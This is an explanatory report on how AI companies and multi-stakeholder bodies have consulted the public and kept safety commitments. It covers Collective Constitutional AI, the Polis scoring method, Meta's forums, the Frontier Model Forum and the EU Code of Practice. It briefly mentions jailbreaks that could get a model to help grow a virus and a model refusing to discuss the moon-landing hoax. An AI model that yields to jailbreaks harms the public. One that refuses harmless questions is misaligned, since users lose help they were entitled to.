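In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of principles the company compiled from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, asked members of the public to write a different one.

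A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a trial run. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the screen may have removed a large part of the public, including people who never use AI but are affected by it.

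Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because putting this in a model's constitution doesn't make the model able to report anything. But a company can report illegal activity, so dropping the statement also removed a reasonable question about company policy.

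### How Polis finds agreement

A simple vote count would let the largest group of like-minded people win every time. Polis looks for statements that people who usually disagree both support. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it works:

1. Polis records each vote as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for a pass. Nobody votes on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
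2. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map, using a standard statistical method that finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct.
4. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement, as (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2). It multiplies the groups' estimates together to get the statement's score.

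The added 1 and 2 matter only when a group has cast few votes. They give a statement that one person has seen and liked 2/3 support instead of 100%, and a statement that nobody has seen starts at 1/2.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 98 | 40 | 69% | 99/102 × 41/102 = 0.39 |
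| Y | 65 | 65 | 65% | 66/102 × 66/102 = 0.42 |

X would win an ordinary vote, but Y gets the higher score because most people in both groups support it. The score is a product, so one low number keeps it low however high the others are.

However, Polis's score doesn't always match what people usually mean by common ground. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a group of 70 people, a group of 30, and two statements that each have 60 approvals. In the first case, 60% of each group approves, so the score is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the second, all 30 people in the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large group do, and the score is about 0.43. Polis therefore ranks the second statement higher, even though most of the large group doesn't support it.

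This flaw probably did no harm to the public constitution. Its participants fell into two groups, and the lowest score among the statements the researchers kept was 0.723. Neither group's estimate can exceed 1, so every statement they kept had estimated support of at least 72% in both groups. If the two groups supported the lowest-scoring statement equally, its estimated support was about 85% in each.

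Blair and colleagues' other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Polis divides people once, along the lines that best explain their votes overall, and may miss a division that matters a great deal on a particular question. To score a statement, they would instead take every other statement in turn, split people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and check how well the statement being scored does on both sides. Averaging over all these splits makes the result depend less on any one way of drawing the groups. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation of Polis's score by the Computational Democracy Project, one of the organisations behind Polis, also warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

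Polis can still overlook a small minority. Suppose 1,000 voters fall into two groups of 500, and 50 of the voters are blind. If all 50 oppose a statement but are split evenly between the groups, and everyone else agrees, the statement still scores 0.90. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a public constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Polis is much fairer than a simple majority vote when a minority is large and united enough to form its own group, but it gives little protection to minorities that are too small or divided to do so.

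### What the public constitution did to a model

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution. They merged statements that overlapped and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The instructions take this form because Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare possible answers to a prompt and pick the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes answers of that kind more likely. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, and kept everything else the same, including the random seed.

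About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. The table compares the two models.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
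| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people | 6 Elo points | 8 Elo points |
| Harmlessness, as judged by people | 0 Elo points | 22 Elo points |

Elo points, which come from chess, measure how often one side beats the other. The gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The gap in harmlessness only just was, and it means that people would prefer the standard model's answer about 53% of the time. (The paper's own table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text treats it as harmlessness.)

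The models also differed in tone. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why scientists agree it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model seems to have declined more often to take a side on political questions, so its answers matched the views of every American political group slightly less well than the standard model's did.

This is good evidence that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted, and those conflicts involve the most difficult choices, such as whether to give a worried parent accurate information that could also help someone hurt a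 child.

The public model was an experiment rather than a product, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic kept control of the writing, and when it later wrote a new constitution for Claude, it sought feedback from people in different fields and traditions.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

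OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. OpenAI said the results would not bind the company.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes several projects of this kind from the same year. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, built a chatroom in which an AI questioned focus groups, summarised their answers and turned them into policy ideas for the participants to vote on. In another project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, people talked individually to a chatbot, which reduced each conversation to a few values. This can leave out much of what people said. A teacher might spend twenty minutes explaining when a chatbot should help with an essay and when it should refuse, and the chatbot might record only that the teacher values learning. Hardly anyone disagrees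 with that value, and it is too general to determine when a model should help.

OpenAI's later work avoided this problem by asking people about particular answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's long document on how its models should behave.

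OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably makes the Model Spec look somewhat better than it is. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec. The Spec is also vague in places, and a different model might apply it differently.

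Where participants disagreed with the Spec, researchers and an AI model drafted changes, and staff reviewed them. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they were not feasible. It said the accepted changes would appear in the next version of the Spec. It did not check with the participants that the proposed changes matched what they had meant.

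OpenAI had a serious reason for not simply doing what people preferred. Someone who sees one persuasive political message may find it harmless, but a company has to consider what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them, each written for its recipient. The participants never considered that question because nobody asked them to, and they might have answered differently after a weekend of discussion.

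### Meta's Community Forums

Meta runs its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using Deliberative Polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1990s. The aim is to find out what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider a question properly.

Participants answer a survey, read or watch balanced briefing materials, and discuss proposals in small groups. The groups send questions to a panel of experts, and everyone then answers the survey again. Participants don't have to reach a consensus. Stanford's software runs the video discussions, managing the queue of speakers and privately prompting quiet people to talk.

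The forums are much cheaper to run without a human moderator, and there is some evidence that they still work. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on Stanford's platform without a moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

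Meta lists five forums. The figure for the second forum comes from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

| Year | Subject | Participants | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | 257 | Five countries |
| 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds | More than 6,300 | 32 countries |
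| 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
| 2024 | Personalised and human-like AI agents | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| 2025 | Uses of AI agents | 503 | India, United States |

Participants in the 2023 forum considered 38 proposals, on subjects ranging from which sources a chatbot should use to whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with one. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that a polling firm interviewed more than 16,000 people in the four countries and asked whether they would like to take part. About 5,500 said yes, nearly 4,000 of those were invited, and 1,545 took part and completed the final survey.

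The report says that the results hold for each country's general population because the pollsters weighted them to match it on characteristics such as age, gender and education. But these weights can't correct for interest in the subject. Someone willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may well like them more than a neighbour of the same age and education who declined. The forum also had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys without joining the discussions. This group helps to show what the discussions changed, but it can't show how people interested in the forum differed from everyone else, because its members came from the same interested pool.

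Participants generally thought better of AI by the end of the weekend. The share who believed it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data, which suggests that the weekend didn't simply promote AI.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the forum informed the company's approach to chatbot memory, because participants overwhelmingly accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations if people knew about it. It also reports that the forum helped designers decide to give AI agents a more neutral manner by default.

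The finding on memory suited Meta, since a chatbot that remembers its users is more useful and harder to leave. People may still want this, and the 2024 forum reached much the same conclusion in five very different countries. But Meta's acceptance of a finding that suited it is weak evidence that the forum influenced the company. The change to the default manner is slightly better evidence, though Meta says only that the forum helped its experts decide, and doesn't say what they would have done otherwise. The clearest example is the 2022 forum on bullying, which Meta says played a direct role in its decision to add mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to its virtual worlds.

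After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and Stanford said it would hold calls with past participants to tell them what Meta had done. Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for the 2025 forum, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Sharing a forum spreads its cost and makes it harder for one company to bias the questions. It also lets each of the six companies leave it to the others to act on the answers.

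### Anthropic's questions in 2026

Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted at the end of 2025. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of respondents shared it. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth.

Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this result, but it is awkward for every exercise described here, because people who don't trust a company to make the decisions are unlikely to feel much better if it asks for their opinion first.

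Anthropic also held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion led to an experiment based on the observation that people often behave better when they can turn to a mentor. Researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misbehaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), though the researchers don't yet know whether the reminder or the pause to use the tool made the difference. The link between the discussion and a measured change in the model is unusually clear, probably because the participants offered an idea that researchers could test rather than a preference to weigh.

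In July 2026 Anthropic invited everyone to send in their hardest questions about AI. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) says the company will "publicly track and report the specific actions" it takes, and will be clear about where it falls short. The invitation was also an advertising campaign by the agency Mother, as The Stable's *Mother Anthropic invites the world to ask hard questions about AI* reports, but it could also be useful. The questions will come from people who care enough to write, so they won't represent the public, and Anthropic can choose which to answer. Anthropic's report would be most informative if it included some questions that led the company to change a plan and some that it decided to do nothing about.

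### Who asks, who answers and who decides

AI companies have mostly asked the public how a model should talk to people. They haven't asked whether to release it, how fast to build the next one or who should get the profits. For example, a teacher could have used Polis to propose that an AI refuse to write pupils' essays. If she had proposed delaying the model's release from September to January, the moderators would probably have removed her statement, because a model's constitution can't change its release date. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out company governance, and they worry that the method could draw attention away from it.

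A company has some good reasons to choose what it asks the public. It knows which decisions are coming up, and people give more useful answers to specific questions than to a request for their thoughts on AI. It could keep those advantages while letting an outside body add a few questions. If the company refused to ask one of them, that would also be informative.

Critics also complain that the samples are tiny compared with the number of people affected, and OpenAI lists this among its own study's limitations. The main problem is using 1,000 people to represent many different countries. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the population is ten million or a billion. But a third of OpenAI's participants were in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 in each of the other 18 countries. Even a perfectly random sample of 37 has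 a margin of error of about 16 points, which is too large to show whether a country narrowly supports or narrowly opposes a rule. OpenAI also required everyone to read English, which excludes most people in many of the places where its models are used.

The most serious objection is that no company has to follow the results. The usual reply is that companies shouldn't have to, because nobody elected the participants, who don't answer for the consequences and may not have seen evidence on matters such as how criminals use a model. Those are good reasons not to let 1,000 people write a company's rules by vote, but a company could still promise beforehand to adopt whatever at least 80% of participants support after discussion, or else publish its reasons within three months. OpenAI has come closest to this, by announcing that it had rejected some proposals and discussing why. If it had made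 the promise before it saw the answers, it would have been harder to keep only the convenient ones.

### Giving stakeholders ownership or votes

In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the public constitution, argues that AI companies should go further and give the public a formal place in how they are run. Its reasons are that what the market values often differs from what is valuable to society, and that companies with a social mission tend to drift towards profit. It gives the example of Etsy, an online marketplace that, under pressure from investors, gave up its plans to become a public benefit corporation.

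One proposal from the Collective Intelligence Project is to give employees shares with extra votes. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, did this when it went public in 2021. Each employee share carried ten votes, which would let employees outvote everyone else with a little over 9% of all the shares. The Collective Intelligence Project admits that employees can't necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest when a small number of them stand to make a lot of money. OpenAI's staff had no votes in 2023 and still got their way, so extra votes might do more for ordinary employees, such as testers and support staff, than for engineers whom a company would struggle to replace.

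A stakeholder council would be a rotating group of outside experts and ordinary citizens. It could have a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does, or a seat on the board of directors. Even if the council's director were always outvoted, they would see the same papers as the other directors and could make them explain, before a release, why they were ignoring the council's advice. No public consultation so far has given its participants this access or the power to demand an explanation.

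The other proposals protect a company's purpose instead of giving a group a say in its decisions. A perpetual purpose trust can own a company permanently to serve a mission, as one does at the clothing company Patagonia. A golden share, which is simpler, would let an outside organisation block a short list of actions that violate the mission and leave everything else to management. Its value depends almost entirely on that list. If the list included "unsafe releases", the parties would end up in court over the meaning of "unsafe". A ban on selling the company or removing an independent safety committee would be much easier to enforce but would prevent far fewer harmful decisions.

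The Collective Intelligence Project warns that a company that waits too long to set up a trust may be unable to do so without upsetting powerful stakeholders. It adds that a company under such a trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can borrow or sell shares, and that frontier AI developers have generally not broken even. Even successful shared ownership may not last. Visa began as a cooperative of banks, which trusted it partly because they owned it, but it later passed to ordinary investors.

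OpenAI and Anthropic could try a modest version of this without changing who owns them. The OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask a citizens' council to nominate a candidate for the next board seat it fills.

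## Organisations that join companies with governments and civil society

A company that runs its own public consultation chooses the questions, the participants and what to do with the answers. A multi-stakeholder organisation brings companies together with civil society groups, universities or governments, and takes some of those choices away from any single company. It usually has its own staff, budget and board. Forestry, mining and clothing companies have joined such organisations for decades, so researchers know much more about the effects of these organisations than about the effects of consultations on chatbots.

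### What these organisations do

Suppose the association of schools takes its worries about undetectable AI-written homework to such an organisation. The organisation could set an agenda by bringing six AI companies together to discuss the subject. It could share information by collecting cases from schools in different countries. It could write a norm that homework tools for minors should log what they write, and certify tools that pass an auditor's check for this. It could also hear a complaint from a teacher whose pupils used a certified tool that kept no log.

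Companies give up very little by attending a discussion, but more by submitting to an auditor who can withdraw a certificate their customers care about. This is one reason AI has many organisations that hold discussions and few that certify anything.

Success at one of these jobs is poor evidence of success at another. A report on homework might give companies better information. It might also have more legitimacy if teachers helped to write it, because the public would have better reason to accept its advice. But the schools want companies to change their conduct, and companies might still sell the same products.

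### The Partnership on AI

The best-known organisation of this kind in AI is the Partnership on AI, founded in 2016. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft initially funded it with multi-year grants. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The partnership later planned for a board of 18 directors and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders, as announced in its *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*.

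The Partnership's board has nine directors from companies and nine from nonprofits, so the nonprofits could block a proposal that every company wanted but couldn't pass one alone. That is more formal power than civil society has at any AI company. The directors decide on overall strategy and new members, but have no say over the findings of particular projects. This prevents companies from suppressing an inconvenient recommendation, and nonprofit directors from insisting on a strong one. The Partnership's votes also can't require a member to change a product.

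Companies provided 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropists the other 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The main corporate contributions come without conditions, so a company can't pay for a particular result. But if companies that supplied half of the corporate money left together, the Partnership would lose more than a quarter of its income.

Its work is easiest to trace in synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. Eighteen supporters of its guidelines, including Google and the African civil society group Code for Africa, submitted case studies describing how they applied the advice. Outsiders can rarely see how organisations apply voluntary guidelines. But the organisations wrote about themselves, and a case study can't show whether a company would have labelled its AI-generated images without the guidelines.

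Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. It had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had also found no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and recognised that an organisation whose members disagreed so widely would never call for them.

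The first complaint is about how the Partnership worked, but the second would apply to almost any organisation that needs companies and their critics to agree. Access Now also had good reason that year to think that campaigning would achieve more. In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police, at least for a time. All three companies were founders of the Partnership, and they acted within weeks in response to public anger.

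Two other campaign groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and Article 19, which defends free expression, were still listed as partners in the Partnership's 2025 report. So were OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but Anthropic was not.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum does not try to balance companies with other groups. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each member company.

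| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | More than 100 companies, charities, universities and other bodies | Six companies |
| How to join | Apply to the board | Show the ability to build or widely deploy frontier models, a safety record and an intention to contribute |
| Board | Equal numbers from companies and nonprofits | One director from each company |
| Funding | 53% from companies, 47% from philanthropy (2025) | Members' fees; revenue of $3 million (2025) |
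| Main work | Guidelines and reports on AI's effects on society | Technical guidance, research grants and confidential information sharing |

The Frontier Model Forum promised in its launch announcement, *Our purpose*, to set up an advisory board within months, "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In a 2024 version of *Our mission*, it still promised an advisory board, with members from academia and civil society. The Forum has since removed that sentence and now mentions only a board of representatives from its member companies.

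There is a decent argument for keeping the Frontier Model Forum small. If OpenAI finds a way to trick its models into helping someone grow a virus, the same trick may work on Claude, and Anthropic should hear about it that day. OpenAI couldn't safely tell a hundred organisations. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share this kind of information. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), and that this has helped them make their models safer.

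That is probably true, since a company has good reason to fix a flaw once it knows about it. But nobody outside the Forum can check how much difference the exchange has made. The Forum could publish how many flaws its members shared each year and how long they took to fix them, without describing the flaws.

Members also use the Forum for more commercial purposes. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Companies readily cooperate against a common rival, but a civil society member might have asked them to put as much effort into a harm that does not cost them money.

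The Forum's clearest public result is research. It now manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund financed by the Forum's founders and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test.

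Forum members have also kept voluntary commitments better than other companies, but membership may not be the cause, because a company needs a safety record to join.

### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

Neither organisation had to produce rules that companies would follow. The European Union tried to produce such rules with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

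The European Commission opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, their business customers, civil society and universities. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the drafts. Participants could comment on the drafts but not vote on them, so this was a consultation, though far more detailed than a company's survey about its chatbot.

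One of the four working groups covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the severe, large-scale dangers that the Act calls systemic risks. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that each group expected to meet three times. If the participants had divided evenly, each group would have had about 250 members. Giving every member two minutes to speak would have taken more than eight hours, so most had to rely on written comments.

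The companies that made the models also attended a separate workshop on 23 October 2024, and the European Commission said that the first draft drew on it as well as on the general consultation. When the third draft came out, the Commission offered them further workshops and said the experts planned to invite civil society groups too. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies were still getting privileged access in the final weeks.

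The Commission had a sensible reason to meet the companies separately. They knew most about whether the measures would work and would have to carry them out, and a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been useless. But a company can threaten not to sign, which gives it leverage that a children's charity lacks, even when both have the same chance to comment.

The text changed considerably between drafts.

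| Version | Date | Main features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline for discussion, based on the consultation and the companies' workshop |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detail, after comments from the working groups |
| Third draft | March 2025 | No performance indicators; discrimination and privacy only on a list of optional risks |
| Final version | 10 July 2025 | The required list still leaves out fundamental rights, but companies must also look for other systemic risks |

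Companies had attacked the second draft of the AI Act Code of Practice. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach". Another lobbying paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, from the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the people leading the working groups as members of civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, however, found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the same process, Euronews (2025) reported.

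The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) then gave companies some of what they wanted. It contained two commitments for all makers of general-purpose models and another 16 for those whose models posed systemic risks. It left out the performance indicators that would have made these commitments easier to measure, with a note that readers should not expect them in the final version.

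Civil society groups objected most strongly to the list of optional risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the AI Act names harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples of the dangers. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that companies could withhold information about any optional risk they had not selected.

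The final version partly reversed this. According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies still don't have to assess fundamental rights as one of the listed risks, but they must draw up their own list of other risks that could be systemic. Each company can therefore decide whether discrimination belongs on its list. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that legislators had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions" (*European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code*).

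The text moved towards the companies' position after they complained and towards civil society's after it complained, but the order of events can't prove that lobbying caused the changes. The drafters had their own legal argument for the third draft. They thought that systemic risks had to come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and that the businesses using a model were better placed to prevent discrimination in, say, hiring. Lobbying may have made that argument more attractive to them.

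The campaigners also complained to the EU's Ombudsman in June 2025 that consultancies helping the drafters had conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, one of the loudest critics of the Code, refused to sign, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

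Outsiders may find it even harder to influence the technical standards that the AI Act also relies on. These come from private European bodies that have traditionally dealt with matters such as machine safety. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) objects that industry has long dominated these bodies, and that they will now decide how to put rules on fairness and fundamental rights into practice.

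### What older schemes achieved

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that studied multi-stakeholder organisations for about a decade, has made the most sweeping criticism of them. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, on subjects from palm oil to private security. Only about one in eight had representatives of the people affected, such as farm workers or local communities, on its governing body. Many were poor at detecting abuses, and the report found little evidence that the initiatives protected people. It concluded that they can be useful places to learn and build trust, but that governments shouldn't rely on them to hold companies to account.

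Defenders of these schemes usually reply that nobody meant them to replace the law. Where the government never inspects plantations, a private auditor may be the only person who does. Defenders can also point out that MSI Integrity mostly examined how the initiatives were designed. To learn whether a scheme changed what companies did, researchers need to compare its members with similar companies outside it.

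Researchers have made such comparisons for the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber from well-managed forests. Its members form economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes, so campaigners have far more formal power there than at the Partnership on AI. Independent auditors check each forest, though the forest's managers pay them.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to apply for certification. Suppose a certified forest lost 3% of its trees in the five years before certification and 2% in the five years after. If losses in similar uncertified forests fell from 3% to 2.2% over the same period, certification accounted for only 0.2 percentage points of the improvement.

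Two studies used versions of this method and reached different answers:

- **Indonesia:** Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared villages in certified and uncertified logging areas of Kalimantan. Between 2000 and 2008, certification reduced deforestation by five percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%. It also led to more small clearings inside the forest.
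- **Mexico:** Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, found no overall evidence that certification affected deforestation, though they couldn't rule out small, temporary reductions in some forests.

Certification may benefit wildlife even where the number of trees doesn't change. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) placed camera traps in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified, and collected 1.3 million photographs. Mammals, especially large ones such as gorillas and forest elephants, appeared more often in the certified areas. The study compared different areas at one time, so it is weaker evidence that certification caused the difference, since better-run companies may have been more likely to seek it.

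Certification can therefore change what companies do, but not reliably. Forests are also easier to check than AI models, because a satellite can photograph the same trees every year, whereas a company may update its model several times between audits.

These organisations have been better at getting information published than at changing conduct. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, governments and companies publish what oil, gas and mining firms pay to the state. Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala (2017) reviewed evaluations of the initiative in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* and found that it had done well at spreading the idea of transparency and setting reporting standards, but that its effect on people's lives was unclear. Citizens who learn how much their government received from oil companies still need some way to influence how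 it spends the money.

There is less evidence about legitimacy, because organisers often count participants instead of asking people whether they accept the result. Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts far more than AI companies, so a truly independent body might win more acceptance, but this doesn't show that the public trusts any existing one. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the EU process, and some of the most active participants still called it unfair.

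One of the strongest examples of companies changing their conduct comes from an agreement with enforceable duties. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed an accord on factory safety that gave unions half the seats on its steering committee and the right to take a brand to binding arbitration. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case, with most of the money going to factory repairs. A school association with a similar agreement could seek binding arbitration over a missing homework log.

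### The companies' own standards body

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it was working on a standards body for the industry, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. The three companies had first wanted the government to oversee it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

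The planned body would go further than the Frontier Model Forum does. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The people being considered as scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

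Its model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA shows that an industry body can be strict, since it fines firms and bans people from the business. But the law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join FINRA, so they can't leave over a rule they dislike and keep trading. A government agency, the SEC, also approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

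The AI companies have not said what powers their version would have, or whether civil society would have seats. Without a law, the organisation could expel a member that released an unsafe model, but couldn't stop the release. It might still have some influence if large customers or insurers refused to deal with companies outside it, much as some timber buyers insist on FSC certification.

Limited membership is another problem. 李 reports that the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models. Some people in the industry also worry that the new body could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set the standards. Mark Zuckerberg had publicly opposed the earlier plan for a body with government involvement. If Meta dislikes the new standards too, it can stay out, as it did with the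 EU's Code.

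## How well voluntary commitments are kept, and why they weaken

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required at the time, to two US presidents and at an international summit. They have also written long safety policies of their own. Researchers have checked many of these promises and found that companies often can't show they kept them, and that some of the most important have become weaker.

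### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test new models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy).

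The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow these promises. President Trump later rescinded the order, and Congress remains deadlocked. The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, so a temporary measure has lasted more than three years.

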